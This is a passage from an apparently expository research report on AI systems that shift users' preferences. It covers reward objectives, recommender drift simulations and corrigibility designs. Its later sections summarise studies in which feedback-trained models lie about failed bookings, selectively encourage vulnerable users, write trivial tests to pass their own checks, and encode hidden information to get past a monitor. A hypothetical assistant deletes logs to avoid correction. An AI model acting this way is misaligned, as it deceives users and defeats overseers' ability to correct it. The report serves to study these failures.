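A system can score each step by the reward function Bob has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time objective and compare it to training recommender systems on clicks, since each click comes from users as they are at the time. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing the theories every time earns −100 for the first step and 100 for each later one, for a total of 100H − 200.

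| Number of steps | Do nothing | Show the theories every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With a horizon of three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Sceptical Bob's objection counts only once, because Bob is no longer sceptical after the first step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for models with two reward functions, a permanent change from one to the other, and no chance events. If the person can get a higher average reward after the change than they ever could without it, a system with this objective will cause the change if its horizon is long enough.

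An objective that uses only Bob's ratings at the end is worse still. After a single step of theories, converted Bob gives that step 100, whereas sceptical Bob would have given 10 for being left alone. Converting him therefore yields more reward after just one step. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles this objective, because people rate a response after it has affected them.

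### Which self does each design serve?

The designs covered so far all avoid letting the system choose its own evaluator in this way. They correspond roughly to three other objectives in the dynamic-reward model, where R_θ is the reward function for cognitive state θ.

- The initial-reward objective adds up R_θ0, the function that the person had at the start, over every step. A frozen preference model does this.
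- The natural-shifts objective scores step t by the functions that the person might have had at step t if the system had done nothing, each weighted by its probability. Counterfactual reward functions work this way.
- The privileged-reward objective scores every step by one chosen function, R_θ*. A direct learner does this once it is sure which function is the true one.

Two more of Carroll and colleagues' characters, Derek and Diana, help to compare these objectives. Derek, adapted from an example by Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start writing, but he would hate a poet's life once he had it. Diana is the tired woman with the AI personal trainer. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with tiredness in place of scepticism and nudges in place of conspiracy theories.

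The table shows the best policy for each character under each objective. At the start, Bob is a sceptic, Derek is an ambitious man who doesn't write, and Diana is tired on the sofa. The entries for the real-time objective assume at least three steps.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show the theories | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone |
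| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone |
| Privileged, using the starting self | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone |
| Privileged, using the changed self | Show the theories | Leave him alone | Nudge her |

Every design in the table that protects Bob from conversion also pushes Derek into a life he hates. The real-time objective protects Bob least, but it is the only one that would take Derek's misery into account.

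### Serving a preference by destroying it

An assistant that serves Derek's original preferences has a reason to change them. Those preferences favour being a poet, and becoming one changes them. The best outcome by his original preferences is therefore one in which he no longer has them, and the assistant moves him towards it.

Carroll and colleagues give Derek's life as a poet a score of −10 per step under the reward function he has while living it. Suppose his original ambition gives the same life 10 per step. Ten steps of poetry then score 100 under the assistant's objective and −100 under the reward function Derek has as a poet. The gap can be arbitrarily large because the assistant's objective doesn't count the poet's reward function.

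The natural-shifts objective evaluates Derek's life by the preferences he would have had without the assistant, but this gives the same result as using his original ones. Without the assistant, he would have kept dreaming of poetry and never written any, so he would not have had the experience that might have changed his mind.

A current-reward-function agent behaves differently because it updates the reward function at every step. It encourages Derek until he becomes an unhappy poet, then reads his new reward function and stops. If he gives up writing and his old ambition returns, the agent starts encouraging him again. This cycle could repeat for years, and each time the agent encouraged him, it would be acting correctly by the reward function he had at the time.

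With a path-specific objective, the result depends on what the designers treat as delicate. If that includes Derek's motivation, the assistant gets no credit for poems he writes only because the assistant motivated him, and it has no reason to encourage him. If the designers hold only his opinion of poetry fixed, the assistant pushes him as before.

Derek's case isn't a decisive objection to serving original preferences. Carroll and colleagues stipulate that his greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. If he knows this and still prefers that life, some people would say an assistant that helps him has respected him. Carroll and colleagues judge the outcome undesirable because they think it is wrong to keep someone constantly unhappy for a goal that person no longer has.

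### Lock-in

The examples so far assume that Bob is a sceptic when the system arrives. If he is already a believer, the initial-reward objective scores every step by the reward function he has as a believer, so the best policy is to show him the theories forever. If he later comes to doubt them, the system keeps showing them and converts him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, applying to a single person a term from discussions of whether advanced AI could freeze a whole society's values.

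Their more realistic example is a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants before treatment starts. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if the user would have come to question them.

Measuring the preferences again from time to time helps if the person has changed in spite of the system. But if the system has kept Bob a believer, he will give the same answers as before, so the new reward function will match the old one. This match would look like evidence of a stable preference.

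Remeasuring can also prolong a change the system did not cause. Suppose Bob starts as a sceptic and a friend converts him. A system with a frozen copy of his original reward function continues to do nothing, and he returns to scepticism. A current-reward-function agent reads the new function, starts showing him the theories and keeps him converted. If it were TI-considering, it would also have had a reason to keep the friend away beforehand, since it could predict that it would later act on the new function.

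For the natural-shifts objective, the result depends on when the counterfactual begins. Suppose Bob is a believer at the start but would become a sceptic again by the second step if the system did nothing. A system that forecasts this only once, at the start, shows him the theories for one step, because it evaluates that step by a believer's values, and then stops. A system that makes a new forecast at every step keeps showing him the theories, because he is still a believer each time and it therefore plans to stop only after one more step.

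A direct learner has a record of Bob's answers instead of a starting snapshot. Suppose it assumes that his function never changes and that his answers are right 80% of the time. It begins with even odds between the sceptic's function and the believer's, and Bob gives ten answers as a sceptic. His friend then converts him and keeps him supplied with theories. With Bob's scores, showing the theories becomes the better choice once the believer's function is more than about 35% probable. That probability is 20% after nine answers from converted Bob and 50% after the tenth, which is when the system switches. Because it treats his change of mind as a run of mistakes, it adapts more slowly the more sceptical answers it has on record. If it had a thousand, Bob would have to give a thousand answers as a believer before it switched.

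How a design handles changing values matters even without manipulation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* lists cultural drift, the passing of generations and sudden changes in the environment as ordinary reasons for values to change. A designer can model the hidden function as changing over time, so that recent answers count for more. The learner then adapts faster to a change in the user's values, whether the user has grown wiser or been talked into something.

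### Two cases with the same structure

Bob and Diana get the same treatment in every row of the table because the objectives use only scores and transitions, which are the same in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that a system should protect sceptical Bob but side with energised Diana. If so, no general rule for combining the reward functions can give the right result for both, even in a single system that might meet either of them.

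The argument depends on the assumption about Diana, which Carroll and colleagues do not fully commit to. They grade leaving Diana alone as more or less acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. By those grades, a system that leaves both people alone does nothing seriously wrong. A system that never pushes anyone would be a poor personal trainer, but its policy is consistent, so the argument is weaker against designers who are willing to build one.

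Even this policy depends on when the person sets up the system. If Diana sets up the trainer on a day when she is full of energy, the initial-reward objective will nudge her every day after that, including days when she is tired and wants it to stop. Many people who hire a trainer want this. If Bob sets up his system while he believes in conspiracy theories, the same objective will keep supplying him with them indefinitely.

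Armstrong and one of his critics each compared heroin with something harmless. The critic, commenting on *Heroin model*, replaced the heroin with a single sock. The system gives someone one sock, and they go looking for another. The formal structure is the same, but nobody would object. Armstrong's *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* compares heroin with strawberries. A person feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries, but would come to love them after a few tries. It seems fine for an AI system to argue them into trying some, and it would be wrong for the system to prevent them from ever acquiring new tastes. It doesn't seem fine for the system to argue them into trying heroin.

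The system argues in the strawberry case and uses force in the heroin case, so a designer might try to allow argument and forbid force. Armstrong replies that the two may be almost the same for a sufficiently powerful system, since it could find an argument that works on anyone. The designer would then have to say which arguments count as fair. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* calls the assumption that connects behaviour to preferences a "bridging law", and the judgement about heroin and strawberries would have to be part of it.

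A milder version of the problem appears in real data. In a study by Keswani and colleagues, some of the people who chose between kidney patients used fewer of the patients' features in later sessions. An AI system should follow their later choices if they had worked out what they cared about, but their earlier ones if they had stopped thinking about all the information. The record of choices can look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers need to understand why a preference changed before deciding whether to follow the change.

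### Are the numbers fair?

Carroll and colleagues chose the scores for Bob and Diana themselves. They defend these as plausible results of asking a person in each state to rate the options, and they accept that some of their conclusions depend on the scores. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people.

If sceptical Bob gave the theories −1,000 instead of −100, the real-time objective would still favour converting him, but only if there were at least 13 steps. To prevent conversion over 365 steps, he would have to rate the theories below −32,750. But if converted Bob gave only 5 for each showing, the objective would favour leaving sceptical Bob alone over any number of steps, because a step in which he believed the theories would earn less than a step in which he was left alone.

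A defender of the real-time objective could argue that if converted Bob really gets ten times as much from each step as sceptical Bob would have, perhaps the system ought to convert him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument makes two contested assumptions: that we can add up a person's good over time, and that a point means the same to both of the person's selves. They accept the first assumption for all the objectives they compare and try to stay neutral on the second.

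The paper also gives a case in which the real-time objective favors influencing a person who would rather the system did nothing, both before and after the influence. At each of ten steps, the system can influence the person or do nothing. Before being influenced, the person gives 5 to doing nothing and 0 to influence. Afterwards, they give 25 to doing nothing and 20 to influence. Doing nothing for all ten steps earns 50, but influencing the person for nine steps and stopping at the tenth earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because the influenced person gives higher scores to both actions.

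A defender could say that this person is happier after the influence and was wrong to object to it. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect the person's judgement when all their selves agree. That is a view about autonomy that the numbers don't prove, but anyone who rejects it has to trust a comparison between two selves over what both of them say.

The objection about comparisons is a much weaker defence of the initial-reward objective, which uses only one of Derek's reward functions. Doubling every score in that function would not change which policy is best. An assistant that serves his original ambition still pushes him into poetry, and a system that serves Bob as a believer still keeps him a believer, whatever scores their other reward functions would give. The objection applies more to a direct learner that is unsure which function is Bob's. It weighs the sceptic's scores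 against the believer's, so its 35% threshold depends on a point meaning the same in both.

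## Whether removing the incentive stops the influence

Suppose Alice's assistant gains nothing by changing how much she worries about her health. What it says may still make her worry more or less. Removing an agent's reason to influence people therefore protects them only if the remaining influence is small or harmless.

### Two definitions of an incentive

In *Agent Incentives*, the control incentive depends on whether the agent could gain by changing the person separately from everything else it does. Carroll and colleagues instead say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it makes the person's reward function develop differently than inaction would, whatever the reason for the change.

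Their example is an agent rewarded only for acting unpredictably. Its best policy is to act at random, and random actions may well alter someone's preferences. The agent's reward doesn't depend on what happens to the person, so it has no control incentive. Under the other definition, the objective creates an incentive for influence, because successfully training the agent also changes the person's preferences.

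A system can have a control incentive without meeting Carroll and colleagues' definition of an incentive for influence, although they call their definition broader. Suppose the system that can show conspiracy theories to Bob, the sceptic, runs for two steps and scores each by Bob's values at the time. Doing nothing twice scores 20, the most it can get. If it could do nothing in the first step and still convert Bob, it would score 10 and then 100, so it has a control incentive over his beliefs. But it can convert him only by showing him a theory, which he rates at −100, so the best policy leaves him alone and, by Carroll and colleagues' definition, there is no incentive for influence. With a third step, converting him would score higher than leaving him alone, which a designer who looked only at the two-step system's behaviour would miss.

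The designs in this report aim to remove control incentives. Carroll and colleagues consider a constraint that would rule out influence altogether. The system may maximise the person's reward, as judged at each step, only with policies that leave the natural development of their reward function unchanged. Under this rule the system does nothing for Bob, for Derek the would-be poet, or for Diana on her sofa. A product that talks to people all day could hardly satisfy this constraint.

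### Stability

Designers who remove only the control incentive are relying on the agent's unintended effects being mild. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to change it for the worse. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box. The box opens easily when pressed the right way in the right spots, but someone could fumble with it or use it as a mallet without opening it. An agent without a control incentive has no reason to look for those spots.

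Farquhar and colleagues suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and others push them in many directions. A reward program on an isolated computer is another plausible case. Both are hypotheses, because nobody has a general way to prove a system stable, though one bad outcome from ordinary behaviour is enough to prove it unstable. If a variable can be manipulated, some sequence of actions harms it, and an agent might take those actions while pursuing something else. They also point out that earlier designs, including counterfactual reward functions and frozen preference models, relied on an unstated assumption of stability.

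Removing the incentive to influence a user does not always stop the influence. Suppose the content a user finds most interesting, given their present view of the world, would also radicalise them. A recommender that aims only to interest the user will then radicalise them, and it will do so more reliably as it gets better at selecting interesting content.

### When the side effect follows the reward

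Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, describe how an agent can keep manipulating people after the designers have cut the path in the diagram. In their example, a mobile game picks an opponent for each new player and earns whatever the player then spends. The game can manipulate new players by matching them with stronger players who carry an expensive weapon. The new players lose, attribute the loss to the weapon and buy it.

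To remove the incentive, the designers score each match by what the player would buy if they still ranked the weapons as they did at the start. Suppose the game has a cheap longsword and a flashy, expensive sword that is no better, and new players know this. Losing to the flashy sword changes a player's ranking, but the score still uses the original ranking, which favors the longsword, so arranging the loss no longer raises the score.

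If the weapon is an expensive mace instead of a flashy sword, a player who loses to it also learns how to use a mace, so the match changes their knowledge as well as their ranking.

| Opponent's weapon | Weapon the player learns about | Player's ranking | What the player buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Longsword | Both equal | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace first | Mace |
| Mace, scored by the original ranking | Mace | Both equal | Never observed |

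The system has no data for the last row. From the first two rows, it could infer that purchases follow the ranking, in which case the remedy works. It could just as well infer that purchases follow knowledge, predict that players who have encountered a mace will buy one however they rank it, and keep using the trick. With enough players, a few will fit the last row, but they may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on how such players behave.

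In the comments, the researchers behind the control incentive concept agreed that an agent can affect a variable it has no control incentive over. They had added "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. That seems right for the mace, since it pushes players towards spending more, while an ordinary side effect could push them either way.

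Another commenter proposed holding the player's knowledge fixed as well, but noted that each additional variable held fixed leaves the agent less able to do its task. The commenter also gave an example where removing the incentive does help. A site suggests five posts, one at a time, and a user who doesn't click a suggestion leaves. Users click on a post about cats half the time. They click on a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but reading it makes them click on every later panda post.

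| Posts suggested | Expected clicks if opinions can change | Expected clicks if opinions stay as they were |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender that counts real clicks shows pandas, and one that counts the clicks people would make if they kept their original opinions shows cats. But if every available post changed people's opinions, the second recommender would change them too.

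### Drift without a motive

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of a recommender system that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation draws some users and the recommender picks a type of article for each. A user clicks with a probability that depends on their interest in that type. A click earns a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more likely to return. Users also become slightly more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. The simulation runs many recommenders side by side, and every ten steps it replaces the worst with copies of the best-scoring ones. By default, this favours recommenders that draw in predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

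The researchers treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as something a system may fairly earn. They then recalculated the replacement scores using interests the recommender could not affect. They tried three substitutes: users' initial interests, the interests they would have developed under random recommendations, and a simple rule that slightly increases each user's interest in their favourite topic at every step. They ran the experiment for 2,000 steps on each of 100 random seeds.

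All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the random baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. This is a good result for a method that many designers would expect to have significant drawbacks.

Users' interests still drifted, and even a random recommender caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more, because it keeps showing people the same topics and they come to like what they see. The method that rotates recommenders between groups of users slowed drift at first, when it was also slowing the recommenders' learning. It later made them more accurate, so they ended up causing more drift.

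The simulation's designers assumed that seeing a topic always makes people like it more. Real readers also get bored, so an accurate service might move their tastes less, or in another direction. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how much drift to expect outside the simulation. We also can't infer how much of the remaining drift is bad, since Farquhar and colleagues say they don't know what desirable behaviour for users' preferences would be.

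An assistant can hold people back even if it isn't maximising anything. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models people whose assistants keep a running estimate of their values and act on it. Let V be a person's values, M the assistant's estimate of them, and E the values that would suit present circumstances. Leaving out the influence of friends and random exploration, the changes at each step are

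change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V).

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns, α is how strongly it pulls the person towards its estimate, and w is how fast the person learns from experience. Suppose that circumstances change at a steady speed v. Once V and M are moving at that speed too, the first equation puts the estimate v/λ behind the person. Substituting this into the second puts the person behind circumstances by

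(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

Without the assistant, the distance would be v/w. If the assistant's pull is twice its learning rate, the person trails three times as far behind. The assistant gets no reward for this in the model. It acts on an estimate that is always slightly out of date, and the person partly follows it. The effect is smaller when the assistant learns faster. The model assumes the pull exists, so experiments are needed to measure how strong it is in real life.

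### Language models trained on approval

Most experiments with trained language models have studied a related problem, in which the model exploits what people already approve of. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, they collected new conversations and ratings and trained again.

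Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats, some users wanted to take drugs or steal and rewarded the model for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them. In booking chats, the booking tool failed and users disliked being told, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from information about their character and encouraged only them. It scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the booking assistant from lying about its success, but the assistant became more likely to steer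 people away from booking.

A model can flatter someone or lie about a flight without changing what they value. Another experiment is closer to Alice's case. Simulated users ask whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who go ahead enjoy it, and may then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. It influenced the user in one turn and received a better rating in the next. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, and the users were language models. But they argue that a model could find even a small minority of real users who respond this way.

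In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. An audience of 20 simulated people chose between messages, and training favoured the majority's choice. The trained models did worse than their starting versions in 18 of 20 comparisons, on measures such as false product claims, disinformation and populist rhetoric. With one training method, the share of the Qwen model's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the Llama model's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so training on approval doesn't always increase disinformation. Human readers chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Training therefore made the pitches more persuasive to people too, though not necessarily because of the false claims.

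The simulated audience in this study keeps the same personalities throughout, and each message earns its reward immediately, so a model can't gain later by changing anyone now. Scoring its messages by the audience's present reward function would make no difference, because the audience already rewards the misleading ones.

### Evidence from real users

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In one pattern, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Some people who sent messages Claude had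 drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential for harm.

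This is better evidence than a simulation could give that real people can approve of the wrong behavior. It doesn't show that training on approval produced the conversations, and Sharma and colleagues mention that some people may want to defer to an assistant. The share of rated conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not identify the cause.

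The study also needed its own account of what a person values. It treats a value judgement as distorted when the judgement is inauthentic to the person's values, defined as deeper principles that hold across situations and that each person has to discover for themselves. Someone who denies that people have such principles could accept the findings about false beliefs but would need another way to explain what was wrong with the value judgements.

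Other experiments have measured changes of opinion directly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* summarises three, all with models that are now old. Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. In a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic facts about the person it was addressing.

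These results make it hard to assume that people's opinions stay stable whatever an assistant says. But the researchers had set the models up to push a view. The experiments did not measure how far an assistant moves people when it has no such aim, and stability depends on that. The conspiracy study also shows that influence can go in the opposite direction from Bob's conversion, and many people would welcome that influence.

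### Shorter horizons

If an agent gains by changing people now and collecting the reward later, its designers could train it to count only immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to carry out and removes the incentive for influence whose benefit comes late, as with Bob. But it also keeps the agent from accounting for long-term harm. In their example, clickbait gets a recommender more reward at first and then makes users lose trust in its suggestions. A system that looks one step ahead serves clickbait to every user who still trusts it. With a longer horizon, the best policy serves proper news until the final step and only then switches to clickbait. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

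In experiments by Williams and colleagues, models trained with a one-step horizon still learned to manipulate simulated users in conversations of one or two turns. Extending the horizon to as many as ten steps did not significantly increase harm. The researchers attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make long-horizon manipulation more effective.

*MONA*, which adds an overseer's approval to short-sighted training, does better against plans that need several steps. Its 2025 tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model long since surpassed. In one test, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. Ordinary training rewarded both turns together, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. Under MONA, each turn was rewarded only for itself, and the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on independent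 ones than under ordinary training.

In another test, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its wording and get it past a monitor that was looking for it, but with MONA it did not.

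The protection failed when the researchers based approval on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision from each summary, and approved the summary if the decision was right. The agent went back to encoding nationality, this time in the summary's tone, and the frozen copy responded to it. Freezing the evaluator didn't prevent this, because its decisions still depended on what the agent wrote. Approval in MONA therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer before its outcome is known.

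This lowers performance wherever the best plan is one the overseer wouldn't have understood. MONA also doesn't prevent flattery within a single reply, as its developers say. This is a large gap for chat assistants, because much of the harm in the experiments with simulated users occurred within one reply.

### Frozen and live feedback in current training

Current training methods differ in how soon a change in people can reach the reward.

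| Training method | Source of the reward | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender trained on clicks | Users as earlier recommendations have left them | Live feedback |
| Chat model retrained on users' ratings | Users who have talked with earlier versions | Live feedback, in batches |
| Chat model trained with a preference model | A program fitted to past ratings | Frozen reward function |
| Chat model trained on examples generated from written principles | A text by the developers | Frozen reward function |
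| Recommender trained on simulated engagement | A program that predicts reactions from a user's history | Either, depending on how it is used |

Sharma and colleagues report that developers now often train chat assistants partly on examples generated from written specifications, but that human feedback is still central. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain models on new batches of user feedback. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had added a training signal based on user feedback.

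A preference model counts as frozen because nothing the chat model says during training can alter it. But its developers fitted it to ratings that people gave after reading replies. If flattery won those people over, the preference model will keep rewarding flattery, even though the chat model can no longer gain by changing the raters. Freezing the preference model does make it harder to target individuals. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Users reveal much more about themselves during a conversation.

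When an assistant is retrained in batches, the developer's choice of which version to keep can favour long-term influence on users, even if each version is trained with a short horizon. Suppose each version learns only to earn a good rating for its next reply, and one happens to make its users easier to please. Its ratings rise, and a developer who compares versions by their ratings will keep that one and build on it. Selection worked similarly in the simulated recommenders, where the survivors were those whose users had become predictable.

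The set-up in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) could either avoid or create an incentive to change users, depending on how it is used. A recommender proposes several items for a user with a given history. A language model predicts how that user would react to each, for example with a like, a share or a dislike, and the predictions become the rewards. Because the recommender compares items against the same history, this works much like a frozen preference model. But the language model learns how users respond given everything they have seen so far, which may include how earlier items changed them. If a developer used it to simulate long sessions and rewarded total engagement, the recommender could get more reward by changing the simulated user, even though the language model's code stayed frozen. It might then change real users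 in the same way.

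## Whether the agent can still accept correction and legitimate change

People go to tutors and therapists partly to change what they want. Carroll and colleagues note that such influence may be the main reason to build an AI tutor or a therapy chatbot. Designers can protect the standard for judging outcomes from manipulation by putting it beyond the agent's influence. But the agent may then have no reason to help people improve their values, and it may ignore some corrections they make while it runs.

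### Why a process that people can modify is riggable

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it at run time. People usually modify a system because of something they have seen it do, and the agent's policy affects what they see.

Suppose an assistant starts with reward function A, and its developers will switch it to B if they find a fault in its first week. They have a 40% chance of finding one if it leaves its logs alone and a 5% chance if it deletes them. The expected reward function is then

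- 0.6A + 0.4B if it leaves the logs alone;
- 0.95A + 0.05B if it deletes them.

An unriggable process would give the same average reward function under every policy. If the assistant can earn 10 under A and 4 under B, deleting the logs raises its expected reward from 7.6 to 9.7. The developers could remove this incentive by deciding whether to switch with a coin toss, but then they would no longer be correcting faults.

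They could instead treat the right function as a fixed fact and their findings as evidence of it. They would then have to define in advance what counts as a finding and what it implies, and revising those definitions later would make the process riggable again. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify. In the example, if the assistant could shift the chance of a switch by only one percentage point, it would gain 0.06 by deleting the logs, and a small penalty would deter the deletion. But the gain grows with the difference between what the agent can earn under A and under B, so a compromise that works for a minor task could fail for an important one.

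Armstrong's post *learning values versus indifference* describes a related dilemma. An agent that is indifferent to changes in its values accepts them, but it is just as indifferent to learning. Uncertainty about its values gives an agent a reason to learn more about them, but may also give it a reason to manipulate them.

### Changes of mind that the agent ignores

A direct learner with the wrong likelihood can ignore a sincere correction. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with a counterfactual reward function may also ignore a sincere correction if people would not have made it under the baseline policy.

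In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, for example, an agent whose baseline is to stand still gathers rocks. If it happens to cross the user tile, the user sets the parameters to reward diamonds. The agent keeps gathering rocks however many times the user repeats this correction, because the correction doesn't change what would have happened if the agent had stood still.

Similarly, suppose Alice's assistant saves her enough time to take an evening course on farming that she would otherwise have been too busy for, and what she learns persuades her to stop eating meat. Nobody manipulated her, but an assistant whose baseline starts on the day she got it would keep scoring her dinners by a meat-eater's tastes.

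If the designers restarted the forecast from the present at each step, the assistant would accept this change, but also any change it had caused by soothing her. Both changes have the same causal structure, in which the assistant's conduct leads to a new preference. To treat them differently, the designers need some account of how the preference changed.

### Learning without guarding the learning process

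Everitt and colleagues propose a combination that they call "the best of both". The agent learns its reward function by an uninfluenceable process, but it is indifferent to changes in the process itself. At each step:

1. It takes the learning process now in force, such as a rule for inferring Alice's values from her requests.
2. It scores its plans by the reward functions that this process may arrive at, so it can prepare for what it might learn.
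3. It plans as if all its later actions will follow the same process, even if someone is about to replace it.

The third step makes the agent indifferent to changes in its learning process, in the same way that a TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to changes in its reward function. The agent still has a reason to learn, but no reason to prevent people from changing how it learns. If the learning starts to cause problems, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, which turns the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring agent.

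This improves on either design alone when the person making the change is thinking clearly. But suppose the assistant's learning process gives less weight to requests that Alice makes after it has soothed her. It then happens to soothe her, and she tells it to drop this rule and give those requests full weight. The assistant had no incentive to cause this change, because it planned as if the rule would stay, but it accepts the change. From then on, it can have a reason to soothe her, which the old rule had guarded against.

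The assistant would be equally indifferent if an advertiser had talked Alice into the change, and it would have no reason to warn her. Designers could have it check whether she was influenced before it accepts a new process. But Alice must then be unable to switch off the check, or she could be talked into doing that too. This means she can't correct the check if it is wrong.

The combination still has a practical advantage. People give feedback on dinners every day but seldom need to change how an assistant learns, so designers can put such changes through a stricter procedure, such as a waiting period or the agreement of someone who doesn't use the assistant. OpenAI, rather than a user in the middle of a conversation, made this sort of correction when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update.

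### Paying the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a more general method for making an agent accept updates. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates or shutdown that people request through proper channels. The method starts with any goal and changes how it rewards the agent:

1. The agent gets a reward at each step equal to the long-run value that the original goal predicts for its action. It maximises only this immediate reward, but because the reward is a forecast, it can still act with the future in mind.
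2. The agent gets the option of rejecting updates at no cost, so it has no reason to pay for any other way of avoiding them.
3. It receives the reward predicted for rejecting updates, whether or not it rejects them.
4. It receives a small bonus for accepting them.

Suppose the agent gains 10 for completing a plan and loses 1 for unplugging the off-switch, and a person is about to stop it. With a bonus of 0.1, the rewards are as follows.

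| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start the plan and reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Start the plan and accept updates | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch and reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch and accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the transformed goal, the agent does best by starting the plan, leaving the switch alone and letting the person stop it. Hudson's agents learned this kind of behaviour in two gridworld experiments, one on shutdown and one on a major change of goal. The method doesn't penalise blocking updates when the agent loses nothing by doing so, so Hudson advises designers to ensure that the agent loses something if it disrupts the update channel. The method also requires a goal that places no value on preventing updates for its own sake. The 2026 conference version of *Corrigibility Transformation* describes the method as applying to nearly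 any goal.

Hudson aims to get updates accepted at all, and leaves others to choose which of a person's changing preferences to use. A transformed assistant would accept Alice's request whether she was worried or soothed when she made it, provided it came through the proper channel. The transformation also keeps the original goal's other incentives, so the housework assistant would still choose persuasion over tidying.

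### Influence that every version of the person accepts

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that doesn't require designers to say which changes are legitimate. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if, for every cognitive state θ the person could reach,

expected total of R_θ under the policy ≥ expected total of R_θ under inaction.

The designer picks a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one reward function and at least as good by all the rest. The full objective is called ParetoUD.

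The test uses each reward function only to compare the policy with inaction, so the designer never has to weigh one self's scores against another's. The same policies would pass even if converted Bob multiplied all his scores by ten. The test therefore avoids the problem that weakened the defence of the real-time objective.

The drawback is that each possible self has a veto. For sceptical Bob, each showing of conspiracy theories scores 110 points lower than doing nothing, so even one showing fails the test and inaction is the only policy left. The same calculation rules out every nudge for tired Diana. In general, inaction is the only option whenever one reachable self prefers it to everything else.

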